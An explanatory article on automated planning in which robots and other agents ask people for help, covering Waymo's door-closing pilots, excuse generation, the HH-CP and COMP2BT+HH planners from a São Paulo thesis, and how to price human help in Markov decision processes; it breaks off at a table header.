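# Agents that ask humans to change the environment: how planning with human help differs from acting alone

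## What changes when a plan includes another person's actions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds a sequence of actions to take a machine from its current situation to a goal. In the textbook version, the machine carries out every action itself. Some researchers and companies instead let the plan depend on things people do, such as opening a door, pressing a lift button, restarting a phone or collecting a parcel. Here, an agent is a robot or program that chooses actions to reach a goal. The helper is the person whose action or observation the agent's plan relies on. A request is a message asking the helper to do or report something, and the helper can refuse it.

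Driverless taxis are a working example. A car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, cannot drive off when a passenger leaves a door open. Min (2026), in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*, described a pilot in Atlanta that alerts nearby delivery drivers. One offer there paid $6.25 for accepting the job and $5 more for finishing it, according to Gioino (2026), in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*, while drivers on a towing app in Los Angeles have reported pay of up to $24 a door. These accounts describe a service that the company runs around the car, and it is unclear whether the car's own planning software has any part in the decision to ask for help.

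### The closed door in planning terms

A simpler example is a delivery robot with wheels but no arms that has to take a parcel from room 1 to room 2 and has stopped in front of a closed door.

The standard vocabulary appears in a paper by Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*. A planning problem starts from a list of facts about the world that can change. A state settles every fact on the list: robot in room 1, parcel on board, door closed. A goal settles only some of them. The robot has to end up in room 2 with the parcel, and it makes no difference whether the door is open or shut by then. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and effects (facts it adds to the state and facts it deletes). If state s meets the preconditions of action a, the next state is

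(s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

and otherwise the action is impossible. "Drive through the doorway" requires the robot in room 1 and the door open. It adds "robot in room 2" and deletes "robot in room 1". A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

A plan works if the world behaves as expected. A policy is more general because it specifies what the agent does in each situation it may meet, including when someone has just closed the door again. Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *VADER*, write a policy as a function from states to actions, π: S → A. VADER is a robot system, built largely at Google DeepMind, in which a language model picks the robot's next skill from a list that includes "ask for help".

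A dead end is a situation from which the agent cannot reach its goal by its own actions. The armless robot is in a dead end if the closed door is the only way into room 2. A robot with a hand could open the door, so whether a situation is a dead end depends on the actions available to the agent as well as on the building.

### What the robot can do about it

Giving up is the quickest option. Ahn and colleagues compared it with asking for help in a study of 19 volunteers in an office kitchen, where two chairs blocked a robot's way to a table it had to clear. The robot that never asked failed after about 5 minutes. The robot that asked always finished, but it took more than 15 minutes and spent over 65% of that time waiting for replies from a language model on remote servers. The researchers had wondered whether asking would make a robot look incompetent, but the volunteers' trust ratings showed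 no significant difference. Those ratings are weak evidence, because the volunteers also gave similar marks for success to a robot that had finished the job and to one that had not.

A robot that could ask for help with a door may also have another way in. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, says that a robot entering a room with one door has a "hard" dependence on that door, while a robot entering a room with two doors has a "soft" dependence on each. When the dependence is soft, the robot can weigh a detour against bothering someone. It can also do this much earlier, when it plans its route. Veloso's 2013 talk on office robots, *Planning for Symbiotic Robot Autonomy*, contrasted the shortest route with the route that is best once the planner also considers where potential helpers are. A robot that expects to need a door opened may do better taking a longer corridor with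 people in it.

The robot can also report why it is stuck. This is difficult with an ordinary planner, which returns nothing when it finds no plan. For every fact that can change, the program in *Building a connected graph for action reasoning* (Cui and Chen, 2022) generates a "virtual action" that has almost no preconditions and whose only effect is to make the fact true (or false). These actions carry a much larger penalty than real ones, so the planner uses them only as a last resort. In the paper's example, a robot that can move but has no action for opening doors must get from room 0 to room 5. The planner returns four steps: move to room 1, virtually open the door to room 2, move to room 2, move to room 5. The robot cannot carry out the second step, but that step shows which fact is missing, and Cui and Chen suggest using it to explain the problem to a user or to ask for help.

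The diagnosis also affects what the robot should ask for. In a variation, the robot can open doors with the right key but cannot reach the key. The obstacle is now the key's position, so asking a person to bring the key would work as well as asking them to open the door.

Asking goes further than reporting because the plan now relies on the answer. The missing step becomes a human action, in which a helper changes a fact about the world. Some planners handle such actions formally alongside the agent's own. If "a helper opens the door" is on the list of actions, the agent can, in theory, get past a closed door by asking for help, waiting for the door to open, and driving through.

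The remaining option is for the agent to change the environment without help. The armless robot can do little beyond nudging a door that is already ajar, but other machines can do more.

### Changing the environment without a request

In *Perception-Informed Autonomous Environment Augmentation With Modular Robots*, Tosun, Daudelin and colleagues (2017) built a robot from 80 mm cubes that drive, join magnetically and rearrange themselves into different bodies. They added loose wedges and blocks that the robot can carry. One task was to open two desk drawers, but the robot could reach the upper drawer only by standing on the contents of the lower one. The planner searched its library for a body shape that could climb the open drawer and found none. It then compared its map of the surroundings with templates of places where a structure would connect two separate areas, identified the drawer's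 side as a ledge, and had the robot fetch a ramp and put it there. In another task, the robot built a bridge from two wedges and a block to cross a 16 cm gap between tables.

No person had to be nearby or agree to anything, but the method was fragile. In eight runs of each task, the robot succeeded three times with the bridge. For the drawers, the paper's table lists two successes and its text mentions one. Faulty hardware was the most common cause of failure. The robot could also build only what its designers had foreseen, and a library of ramps would not help it with a door handle. When the researchers left the lower drawer empty, the software found no ledge that fitted a template, and the robot was stuck again.

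Designers can instead change the workspace before the robot starts. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a restaurant where a robot waiter cannot pass between two tables and has to go around them. Customers do not know this and expect it to take the short way. Adding two barriers makes the long way the obvious one, so the robot's ordinary route matches what people expect. The researchers weigh three quantities: how far the robot's behaviour departs from expectation, the cost of the modifications, and the cost of the robot's plans afterwards. Without the last term, the best design could be to lock the robot in a cage, where it would behave predictably but could not serve anyone.

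The comparison between a one-time burden and one repeated on every trip also applies to the closed door. An automatic door opener is expensive to install but cheap to run, whereas asking takes a little of someone's time at each delivery. Waymo faces a similar tradeoff. At the Atlanta rate of $11.25 a closing, a door mechanism costing $1,000 (an invented figure) would pay for itself after 89 closings. Waymo and its delivery partner DoorDash said that future vehicles should close their own doors, Min reported, but they gave no date. Advance design suits obstacles that recur in a known place, but a request works better for a chair that somebody left in the corridor this morning, because no one could have planned for it.

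### What the agent asks for

The smallest thing a robot can ask for is a fact. For example, its camera may show that a door is closed but not whether it is locked, which a person can check by trying the handle. A step in the plan in which a helper reports a fact the agent cannot sense is called a human observation. It changes the robot's information but not the building. Veloso writes that robots ask for help with what they "cannot do", "do not know" and "do not find", and requests for facts cover much of the last two. If the helper's answer is wrong, the robot will plan from an incorrect state.

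When an agent asks a person to open a door, its plan requires only that the door end up open. The helper can choose how to open it, whether by pushing it, wedging it or calling the caretaker. In VADER, a robot can post the task "open the door" to a shared online service and note a preference for a human helper, but any person or robot on the service can claim it.

Sometimes an agent needs a person to perform a particular act because it lacks the body or the authority to do it. Johnson and colleagues treat the capability to perform a task and the authority to perform it as separate dimensions. A robot without arms needs someone to open a door for it, while a robot that can open the door may still need a person with permission to enter the laboratory behind it, such as a staff member with a badge. Better hardware removes only the first need. *Human Robot Collaborative Assembly Planning* (2020)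 includes a physical limit in its planning rules, which let the robot ask a teammate to attach a part only if none of its own arms can reach and the job is safe for the person.

All of these differ from asking for instructions or approval. A robot that asks "what should I do now?" lets a person choose its next step and then carries it out, while one that asks "may I push the door?" has chosen a step but lets the person veto it. Much of the older work on human control relies on this kind of instruction or approval. Johnson and colleagues describe supervisory control, in which a human oversees autonomous systems and allocates their tasks, and *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) describes simple schemes in which people watch a robot remotely and take over in an emergency. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) includes a system that generates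 a picture of the intended result before the robot begins, so the user can step in.

When an agent requests help, it keeps the plan and the person carries out part of it. A person who reports that a door is locked informs the robot's next choice but doesn't make it, and one who opens the door may not know where the robot is going. Helping is hardest to separate from deciding when the request involves authority. A badge-holder who lets the robot into a laboratory has in effect also approved its entry, perhaps without noticing, which is a reason for such a request to state its purpose.

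### What the agent has to know about the helper

An agent acting alone can ignore other people, but a plan that includes a request depends on whether a helper is there, whether that person is willing, whether they will do the task correctly, and what goals they have of their own. The agent's estimate of these factors is its helper model.

Whether a human is available to help depends on the time and place, and also on how many agents are asking. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and some of them asked remote staff to confirm what was happening at the junction. Gioino quotes Waymo admitting that these requests came in a spike, which created a backlog and added to congestion. Helpers on the street can also be slow because they don't know exactly where the agent is. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human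 Assistance* cites a towing operator who spends between 10 minutes and an hour looking for a stranded car because Waymo does not share its exact location.

In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), people gave the robot the help it needed in most cases. When the robot got stuck, two participants declined to push it because of the physical effort. Others failed to help because they had not fully understood the request. The researchers also compared three ways of asking, labelled Work, Care and Play, and participants were significantly more willing to help under Play than under either of the others. An agent could therefore raise its chances of getting help by changing how it asks for the same favour.

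Several planners assume that people will carry out their steps correctly. *Task Planning with a Weighted Functional Object-Oriented Network* (2019) sets the success rate of every human-assisted step at 100%, unless something impairs the person's ability, and VADER assumes that humans can perform any skill the task needs. Veloso's model of human observers instead uses two probabilities. Availability is the probability of getting an answer, and accuracy is the probability that an answer is right. If, for illustration, these are 0.8 and 0.9, the robot gets a correct answer 72% of the time. Availability doesn't distinguish an empty corridor from a person who walks past without answering, because the robot hears nothing in either case.

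Because execution can fail, the agent needs to check whether its request was carried out. Johnson and colleagues argue that an agent needs to monitor anything it depends on, either by watching it or by waiting for a signal. The delivery robot can look at the door or wait for someone to say "it's open". The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* reports that Waymo tied payment to such a signal, with the extra $5 depending on the driver sending proof.

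A helper's own aims are the hardest of the four to estimate. VADER always approaches the nearest person, and its designers concede that this is a poor choice if that person is mid-conversation. Towing a stranded Waymo pays $60 to $80, less than hiring a flatbed truck normally costs, so an operator may reasonably turn the job down. A helper's aims can also benefit the agent. Waymo cars stuck with a door open play a recorded message asking anyone nearby to shut it, and Jalopnik suggests that motorists caught behind one will do it unpaid to get moving again. If driving around the car were quicker, the same motorists would leave the door open.

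## A planner that asks for a fact to be changed

Much of what a robot needs to know about its helpers is hard to find out in advance. Ignasi Andrés Franch, in a doctorate supervised by Leliane Nunes de Barros at the University of São Paulo, designed planners that work without information about how many people are nearby or what those people can do. The planners use the description of the robot's task to work out what a person might usefully change or look at, and treat each of these as a possible step in the plan. *Human-Help in Automated Planning Under Uncertainty* (Andrés Franch, 2018) gives a proof that such steps make every task solvable, assuming a very capable helper.

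### Excuses: the smallest change that would make a task possible

The method grew out of research on why planners fail. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, who wrote *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010), had worked on a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the camera missed an object on the table, the planner found no plan, and the robot could not tell its user why. The researchers wanted it to report, for example, that it could tidy the kitchen table if the kitchen door were unlocked. They use the word "excuse" for a small change to the starting situation that would make the task solvable. Cui and Chen's virtual actions serve a similar purpose.

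An excuse may add objects but not delete them, and it may not change any fact that contributes to the goal. A fact contributes if, in some state where the goal does not hold, changing that fact alone would make the goal hold. Without this rule, if the robot could not reach the kitchen, the easiest excuse would be to change its starting location to the kitchen.

Many excuses usually remain, so the researchers rank them. In their example, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Locked doors lead to rooms 1 and 2. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. Moving both keys into room 0 is not "acceptable", because moving one is enough. Unlocking the door to room 1 is acceptable but not "good", because a deeper change explains it. If the door to room 2 were unlocked, the robot could fetch the key to room 1 and open that door itself. A "perfect" excuse is a good one with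 the lowest cost.

To find excuses, Göbelbecker and colleagues add "change" actions to the planner's list. The planner can use these only before the robot's first ordinary action, and their costs are set high enough to outweigh the rest of the plan. A standard planner that minimises cost can then find the excuses. On a ring of locked rooms, the faster of two settings took 0.91 seconds for 3 rooms and 822 seconds for 16. The slower setting, which guarantees the cheapest solution to the planning problem, hit its 30-minute limit beyond 12 rooms.

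The cost of a change is only an estimate, they write, because the planner has no way to make the change, though a person might. *Asking Human Help in Contingent Planning* (Andrés Franch, 2017), a two-page outline of the doctorate, turns the change actions into actions for a human. The robot can also ask for help at any point in the plan, whereas an excuse concerns only the initial state.

### Being stuck without knowing all the facts

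The São Paulo planners do contingent planning, in which the robot does not know every fact at the start and an action may have more than one outcome. The robot's belief state is the set of all states it considers possible. If it cannot tell whether a door is locked, its belief state contains one state with the door locked and another with it unlocked. An observation removes the states that don't fit what the robot observed. The robot can take an action only if the action's preconditions hold in every state in the set, so it must know that a door is open before driving through it.

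A plan now has to cover several possible runs, which makes it a policy. Under a weak policy, at least one run reaches the goal, but others may reach a dead end. Under a strong policy, every run reaches the goal without visiting the same state twice. A strong cyclic policy also eventually reaches the goal, but it may repeat states first, as when a robot pushes a stiff door until it opens.

Andrés Franch accepts only strong and strong cyclic policies. He distinguishes three kinds of belief state that rule out such policies and illustrates each with the Wumpus World, a textbook puzzle. In it, an agent crosses a grid to collect gold and dies if it enters the cell of a monster called the Wumpus, which the agent can smell from neighbouring cells.

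| Name in the thesis | Contents of the belief state | Example | Help required |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB1 | Dead ends only | A wall blocks one route, and the Wumpus is in one of two cells on the other | A human action |
| DEB2 | Some dead ends and some states with a way to the goal | Two Wumpuses, each in one of two cells; one of the four combinations cuts off the gold | A human action in the combination that is a dead end |
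| DEB3 | No dead ends, but no step that is safe in every state | The Wumpus is in one of the two cells next to the agent | A human observation |

Information alone cannot get a robot out of a true dead end. If the Wumpus blocks the only route, the robot cannot get past even if it knows which cell the Wumpus occupies. The 2017 outline also included some dead ends in DEB3, so an observation would not always have been enough under that definition. The thesis removed those dead ends from DEB3.

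### What the robot can ask for

For any fact l, where l can also be the negation of a fact, the formal definitions of a human action and a human observation are:

- Human action on l: the precondition is that l is false, and the effect is that l is true.
- Human observation of l: there is no precondition, and the outcome is either "l is true" or "l is false".

The robot's own observations have preconditions, such as standing in the right place. Andrés Franch leaves out these preconditions when a person makes the observation, and gives the example of a rescue robot that asks someone in a helicopter to look for a safe way to a victim.

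One of his Wumpus problems shows how much a single answer can help. The grid is two cells wide and three high, and the agent starts at the bottom left with the gold at the top right. The Wumpus is either directly above the agent or directly to its right. The agent smells it in both cases, so it cannot use the smell to locate the Wumpus. Entering one of the two cells is a weak policy, because the agent survives in one case and dies in the other. If its rules forbid entering a cell that might hold the Wumpus, it cannot move at all.

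The agent instead asks a person whether there is a smell at the top left. That cell touches the one above the agent but not the one to its right. If there is a smell, the Wumpus is above, so the agent goes right, then up twice. If there is none, it goes up, right and up. Either way it reaches the gold after one question and three moves, so the policy is strong.

His first theorem states more generally that human observations always get the robot out of a DEB3 state. The robot keeps asking until only one possible state is left, and since that state is not a dead end, a way to the goal exists. This holds only if the answers can distinguish all the possible states. People can report only facts that the task description lists as observable, so questions cannot distinguish two states that differ only in other facts. The robot's own actions must also be reliable enough that a way to the goal is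 guaranteed to work.

### Turning uncertainty into ordinary facts

Searching through belief states directly is hard because there are so many. One 10×10 Wumpus grid in the thesis has 51,200 states, and any set of these is a possible belief state. That gives 2^51,200 belief states, a number more than 15,000 digits long.

Andrés Franch avoids listing them by using an existing technique that rewrites the problem in terms of what the robot knows. Each fact L becomes two facts: KL, "the robot knows that L is true", and K¬L, "the robot knows that L is false". If neither holds, the robot does not know. The rest of the problem changes to match:

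- A precondition L becomes KL. To drive through a doorway, the robot must know that the door is open.
- An action that makes L true now adds KL and deletes K¬L.
- One of the robot's own observations of L becomes an action that it can take only when neither KL nor K¬L holds. It has two possible outcomes, one for each answer.
- A human action on L requires K¬L and produces KL.

The new problem is fully observable, because the robot always has access to its own knowledge, even when it cannot see the door. An efficient off-the-shelf planner can therefore solve it, a practical benefit that Andrés, de Barros and Delgado (2020) stress in the journal version of the work. The thesis uses a planner called PRP, which first picks a convenient outcome for every uncertain action and finds a plan for that case. It then plans from each outcome it ignored. If one of these is a dead end, PRP bars the step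 that led there and starts again. It returns a weak policy only when it finds neither a strong nor a strong cyclic one.

The translation loses some knowledge of the form "either this or that". Suppose a robot knows that a parcel is either on its tray or already in a bin, and the goal is to have the parcel in the bin. Tipping the tray works in both cases, but the translated problem starts with neither location known, so the planner does not infer that tipping the tray achieves the goal. The thesis makes the same point with abstract letters. If the planner can also ask people for help, the robot could ask someone to check the bin unnecessarily.

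### Shortening the list

If a person can change any fact, the planner has to consider a request for every fact in the task description, which slows the search. It therefore keeps only facts relevant to the goal. It lists the facts in the goal, then adds the preconditions of every action that affects a listed fact, repeating this step until it finds no new facts. For example, the list would include the state of the door but not the colour of the corridor walls.

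According to another theorem in the thesis, this pruning never removes a request that the best policy needs. The resulting planner, HH-CP, still has to consider 138 relevant facts on a 5×5 Wumpus grid and 434 on a 10×10 one.

### How the planner performed

Andrés Franch first ran HH-CP on 15 random Wumpus grids, ranging from 5×5 with 3 hazards to 10×10 with 8. The robot could ask humans only for observations, and each request carried a penalty of 50, compared with 1 for each step the robot took. HH-CP found strong policies for 11 of the grids, seven of them with just one human observation. The other four grids contained true dead ends, so observations could not produce strong policies for them.

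He ran those four again with human actions allowed, at a penalty of 100, and no human observations. Each now had a strong policy with a single human action. The searches took between about 6 and more than 1,200 times as long. On one 5×5 grid, the time rose from 0.22 to 272. The tables label these figures as milliseconds, but the thesis describes the searches as time-consuming, which would make more sense if they were seconds.

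Another experiment varied the help price. A robot had to search for keys to the doors on its way, and the only help available was to have someone open a door. These are the results for a 7×9 grid with four doors:

| Help price | Human actions in the plan | Size of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50,402 |
| 50 | 1 | 2,804 |
| 30 | 2 | 545 |
| 20 | 2 | 153 |
| 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 13 |

The plan's size counts the actions on every branch, so no single run involves 50,000 steps. Most of those actions cover the places where a key might be, and they are unnecessary if a person opens the door.

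These results are hard to reconcile with the thesis's third theorem, that the planner uses human help only when it reaches a dead end. The theorem's only condition is that help costs more than the robot's own actions. Yet the robot asked for help at a cost of 50 on this grid and at a cost of 100 on a 7×7 grid, though it could have solved both alone. The theorem holds only if help costs more than the robot could save by asking. Andrés Franch presents the same behaviour as an advantage, since a robot may reasonably prefer a short plan with one favour to a huge plan with none. Later chapters of the thesis cover how to set the cost of help when the probabilities are known.

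### Asking for the goal itself

Human actions and observations together guarantee a strong or strong cyclic policy for every task, whichever kind of dead end it contains. The proof is that people can change any fact, so "any goal state can be reached from any state".

If a planner can ask a person to make any fact true, including the goal, it may leave the robot with very little to do. Suppose the delivery robot in front of the closed door has the goal "parcel delivered", meaning that the parcel is on a desk in room 2, and every human action has cost h. If someone opens the door, the robot still has to drive through, drive to the desk and tip the parcel off its tray, and these three actions bring the plan's cost to h + 3. Asking a person to make "parcel delivered" true has a cost of only h, so the lowest-cost plan is for the person to do the entire job.

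Raising the penalty h for human help makes no difference, because both plans use exactly one human action, so the gap between them stays at 3. Pruning the list of relevant facts does not help either, because the list starts with the goal.

Göbelbecker and colleagues banned requests for goal facts, but that ban alone moves the problem back by only one step. The robot could ask someone to carry it to the desk and then tip the parcel off without help. This plan totals h + 1, which is still less than the total for asking for help with the door.

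The same weakness appears with harder goals. With two parcels to deliver, handing both to a human costs 2h, being carried to the desk costs h + 2, and having the door opened costs h + 4. The robot therefore hands over both parcels if h is below 2 and asks to be carried if h is above 2. It never asks for the door to be opened, whatever the value of h.

Andrés Franch calls such requests trivial and gives the example of a robot with a broken wheel that asks a person to take it straight to its goal. It is hard to tell how often HH-CP made trivial requests in the experiments, because the tables give the number of human actions but not the facts that people had to change. The single human action that made each of the four Wumpus grids solvable could have been removing a monster or fetching the gold.

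### Asking only for what the robot cannot do

His solution is a second planner, COMP2BT+HH, with a much shorter list. It keeps a relevant fact only if the fact is static, meaning that no sequence of the robot's actions could bring it about, even if every precondition were met. The armless robot has no action that opens doors, so "door open" stays on the list. It has actions for tipping off a parcel and driving to the desk, so the planner removes "parcel delivered" and "robot at the desk".

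| Facts the robot may ask for | Cheapest plan for one parcel | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant facts (HH-CP) | A person delivers the parcel | h |
| All relevant facts except the goal | A person carries the robot to the desk | h + 1 |
| Static facts only (COMP2BT+HH) | A person opens the door | h + 3 |

The restriction solves the problem in this example because the robot has an action that produces the goal. A robot whose goal is a cup of coffee, but which has no action for making coffee, would still have "coffee made" on its list. Asking for that may be sensible, but it is again a request for the goal.

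The comparison used 17 tasks that Andrés Franch had altered so that the robot could not always succeed alone. In one group, a robot sorting coloured balls found a ball with no matching bin. In another, a package was in a city with no links to the others. The shorter list usually led to better plans. On the largest ball-sorting task that either planner solved, the list contained 2 possible requests instead of 306, and the finished plan used 1 human action across all its branches instead of 100. On a 5×9 grid with four locked doors, COMP2BT+HH was about 46 times as fast. The requests were also sensible, such as an extra bin for the odd ball or a key for the locked door.

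Overall, COMP2BT+HH solved 11 of the tasks and HH-CP solved 10, and they failed on different ones. COMP2BT+HH ran out of memory on all three Wumpus grids. In those grids, the gold could be in the same cell as a hazard, which a person could have fixed by moving one of them. The only request the planner generated was for someone to revive the agent. The agent has actions that can kill it but none that can revive it, so "alive" passes the test for a static fact, which checks what the agent cannot do but not whether a person can do it.

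The thesis acknowledges that the guarantee is lost with the shorter list. It cites Göbelbecker and colleagues as having proved that the smallest useful change involves only static facts, but their proof applies only under particular conditions on how the facts depend on one another. Their own puzzle with the two keys is an exception. Unlocking the door to room 2 is a good excuse there, but the restriction would rule it out because the robot has an action for unlocking doors. Other requests, such as moving a key, might still work, but nothing ensures that one always will.

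It is unclear whether any version could keep both the guarantee and a ban on asking for the goal. Göbelbecker and colleagues accept that some tasks have no excuse. For the robot that cannot make coffee, the only change that would help is being given the coffee. A guarantee that covers every task must cover that one, so the planner must be allowed to ask for the coffee.

### What the guarantee assumes about the person

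Even with the full list, the theorem's claim does not quite hold. According to the proof, human actions have no preconditions, but by definition the robot must know that a fact is false before it can ask a human to change it. If a fact is unknown and nobody can observe it, the robot can never make the request. For example, a robot told to make sure that a valve inside a sealed pipe is shut would stay stuck if nobody could check the valve.

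The aims of the 2017 outline included ensuring "human safety and competence", but the thesis defines a human action without any condition on the person. In the small Wumpus grid, somebody has to report the smell at the top left, and in one of the two possible cases that cell is next to the monster. The thesis ends by suggesting that designers could list what people are able to do. That would make the requests more realistic, but the robot could then rely on a solution only where the listed abilities were enough.

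A human action in these plans also always succeeds, whereas a real helper can refuse. The planner could represent this by giving the request two outcomes, "door open" and "door still closed". After a refusal, the robot would be back where it started and could ask again, so the policy would be strong cyclic instead of strong. The robot would keep asking the same person until they agreed, and would never stop if that person had firmly decided not to open the door.

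## How much a request should cost

A designer can discourage a robot from asking for help too often by adding a penalty for each request. The planners in the previous section already included such a penalty, but they modeled only what could go wrong, not how often, so they could not distinguish a route where the robot nearly always needs help from one where it rarely does. In the second half of his thesis, Andrés Franch adds these probabilities. He also assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in, so it doesn't need humans to observe anything for it and can ask them only to act.

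### Planning with probabilities

The thesis uses a goal-oriented Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a starting state and one or more goal states. Taking action a in state s has cost C(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). The robot incurs no further costs once it reaches a goal.

If V(s) is the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal from s, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

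V(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. In words, the best total from the current state is the cost of the best next action plus the average of the best totals from the states that action could lead to. A planner can start with guesses for V and recalculate them with this equation until they stop changing.

A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1. Dead ends are avoidable if the robot has a proper policy from its starting state, and unavoidable otherwise. When they are unavoidable, comparing expected costs doesn't work. A robot in a dead end incurs costs forever, so every policy has an infinite expected cost, whether it fails on 1 trip in 100 or on 99.

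### How a robot copes without help

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, propose two ways to rank policies when dead ends are unavoidable. For a climb of Mount Everest, where failure can mean death, they maximise the probability of success. If S(s) is the best achievable probability from s, then S is 1 at a goal and elsewhere

S(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) S(s′)

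Cost serves only to break ties. For a trip to a concert in another city, they charge a penalty D for failure instead. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but missing the concert wastes only the price of a ticket, so the cheap flight with a risky connection is the better choice. The agent gives up and pays D once the expected cost of carrying on reaches D:

V(s) = min{D, min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)]}

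A penalty for failure can hide large differences in reliability. In one example, the penalty D is 4. One action costs 1 and fails half the time, while another costs 3 and always works. Both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner ranks them equally.

If the penalty D is above some threshold, it produces the same policies as maximising success. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, although 500 was enough on all their test problems. The penalty method was also at least ten times faster.

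### A request in place of giving up

Andrés Franch replaces giving up, which ends the task, with a human action that lets the robot continue. The robot's remaining steps still add to the total cost, and it may get stuck again. Because he assumes that people can always free the robot, a proper policy always exists, and the planner has to decide how much help to use.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. On route A, the robot's own steps cost 2, and it needs help with probability 0.4. On route B, its steps cost 10, and it needs help with probability 0.1. It needs help at most once on either route. If each request for help costs h, the expected cost is 2 + 0.4h for route A and 10 + 0.1h for route B.

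| Help price | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 |
| 30 | 14 | 13 |
| 100 | 42 | 20 |

Route B, the detour, costs the robot 8 more than the other route but saves an average of 0.3 requests per trip. If each request costs h, the two routes have equal total cost when 0.3h = 8, so h is about 26.7. Below that value, the planner chooses the route that needs more requests.

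A robot that works alone and maximises its chance of success would take route B even if it cost 10,000. A robot that incurs a penalty D for failure compares the same sums, with D in place of h, but it can also decline to start. At D = 3, route A has an expected cost of 3.2, which is more than the penalty, so the robot stays where it is. If help cost 3 and the helper could do anything, the robot would ask the helper to deliver the parcel.

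### Three ways to ration help

The planner could simply minimise expected cost if the designer knew the right price for help. Andrés Franch argues that this price is hard to know, because someone who is usually eager to help may refuse when something important is happening, and reply times can be unpredictable. He therefore considers criteria that count the use of help instead of pricing it.

One criterion is to minimise the probability of using help at all, among policies that always reach the goal. The planner keeps two copies of each state, one for trips without help so far and one for trips with help. Let H(s) be the probability that the robot reaches the goal having used help. H is 0 at a goal reached without help and 1 at a goal reached with it. Everywhere else,

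H(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) H(s′)

This equation can have several fixed points, which are sets of values that it leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot can drive back and forth between rooms 1 and 2, and the only way out is for someone to open a door in room 1. The true value of H is 1 in both rooms, because the robot cannot reach the goal without help. The equation sets H in room 1 to the smaller of 1 (ask for the door) and the value in room 2 (drive there), and sets H in room 2 to the value in room 1. Setting both values to 0.3, or both to 0, also satisfies the equation. A planner that uses 0 sends the robot back and forth forever, so it never asks for help and never reaches the goal. Even with the correct value of 1, driving to room 2 ties with asking for the door, so the planner could still choose to drive back and forth.

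Another criterion is to minimise the expected number of human actions. Andrés Franch defines this number as a sum over all possible runs and leaves its Bellman equation for future work. A natural candidate is

N(s) = min over a of [r(a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) N(s′)]

where N is 0 at a goal, and r(a) is 1 for a human action and 0 for one of the robot's own. This has the same flaw, because driving between the two rooms adds nothing to N.

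Prices remove the flaw. If every step costs something, an endless loop has an infinite cost. To keep the number of requests low, the planner can charge the same high price c for every human action and solve the ordinary Bellman equation. To keep the probability of using help low, it can add a penalty D to the first human action of a trip. Before the robot has had any help, the equation is then

V(s) = min{min over own actions of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)], min over human actions of [c + D + V′(s′)]}

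V′ is the lowest expected cost after the robot has used help, and it follows the same equation without D.

The thesis proves that if D is high enough, the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest probability of using help. Expected cost includes D multiplied by that probability, and this term eventually outweighs the others as D grows. However, there is no known procedure for finding a high enough D or for checking whether a given value is high enough. Andrés Franch raises D until the policy stops changing, but the policy could stay the same over several values and still change at a higher one. With the two delivery routes, a designer who tried 5, 10 and 20 would see route A every time and might stop there, although route B needs help a quarter as often.

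### When the criteria disagree

Suppose two policies have the same cost for the robot's own steps. The first asks for help on 20% of trips, three times on each, for an expected 0.6 requests per trip. The second asks once on 40% of trips, for an expected 0.4. Minimising the probability of using help selects the first policy, while minimising the expected number of requests selects the second.

The better choice depends on how the burden of being fetched compares with the burden of each act. Over 100 trips, the triple requests disturb someone 20 times and take 60 acts, while the single requests disturb someone 40 times and take 40 acts. If f is the burden of being fetched and c is the burden of each act, the totals are 20f + 60c and 40f + 40c. The triple requests are therefore less of a burden whenever f is greater than c. A helper who has to cross the building would probably prefer them, but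 one sitting next to the door might not.

Andrés Franch gives the example of a program that asks a user for an address by voice. If it asks for the whole address at once and recognition fails, the user has to type two fields. If it asks for the number and the street separately, recognition is likely to fail only for the street. In a version with ten questions, penalizing only the first request led to the lowest probability that the user would have to type any answers, while penalizing every request led to the fewest typed answers.

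He also claims that if the price per request is high enough, the robot asks for help only in a dead end. The proof treats the cost of carrying on alone as fixed while the price rises, but that cost also rises if the robot may need help later. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of getting down a steep ramp. If it falls, one person has to stand it up and another has to reload its parcel, so trying alone leads to an average of 1.8 requests. Asking someone to unlock a level route takes one request, so the robot should ask before it tries the ramp, however high the price.

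### What the experiments found

The thesis tests these ideas on three standard problems:

- In Navigation, a robot crosses a wide grid and may break whenever it moves north. The risk falls towards the west, to a minimum of 10%. People can put the robot back on the grid.
- In Triangle Tireworld, a car may get a flat tyre on every move, and only some places have a spare. People can supply one.
- In Doors, there is a 50% chance that a key is not in the room where the robot looks for it. People can put the key within reach.

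As the penalty on the first request rose, the probability of using help fell until it levelled off, at a penalty of about 25 in Doors and Triangle Tireworld and about 250 in Navigation. A penalty that works for one task may therefore be much too low for another.

Andrés Franch then compared the penalty with a cost for every request. On the problems below, both led to the same probability of using help but different numbers of requests. The robot's cost covers only its own actions.

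| Problem | Probability of using help | Requests, every one priced | Requests, penalty on first | Robot's cost, every one priced | Robot's cost, penalty on first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
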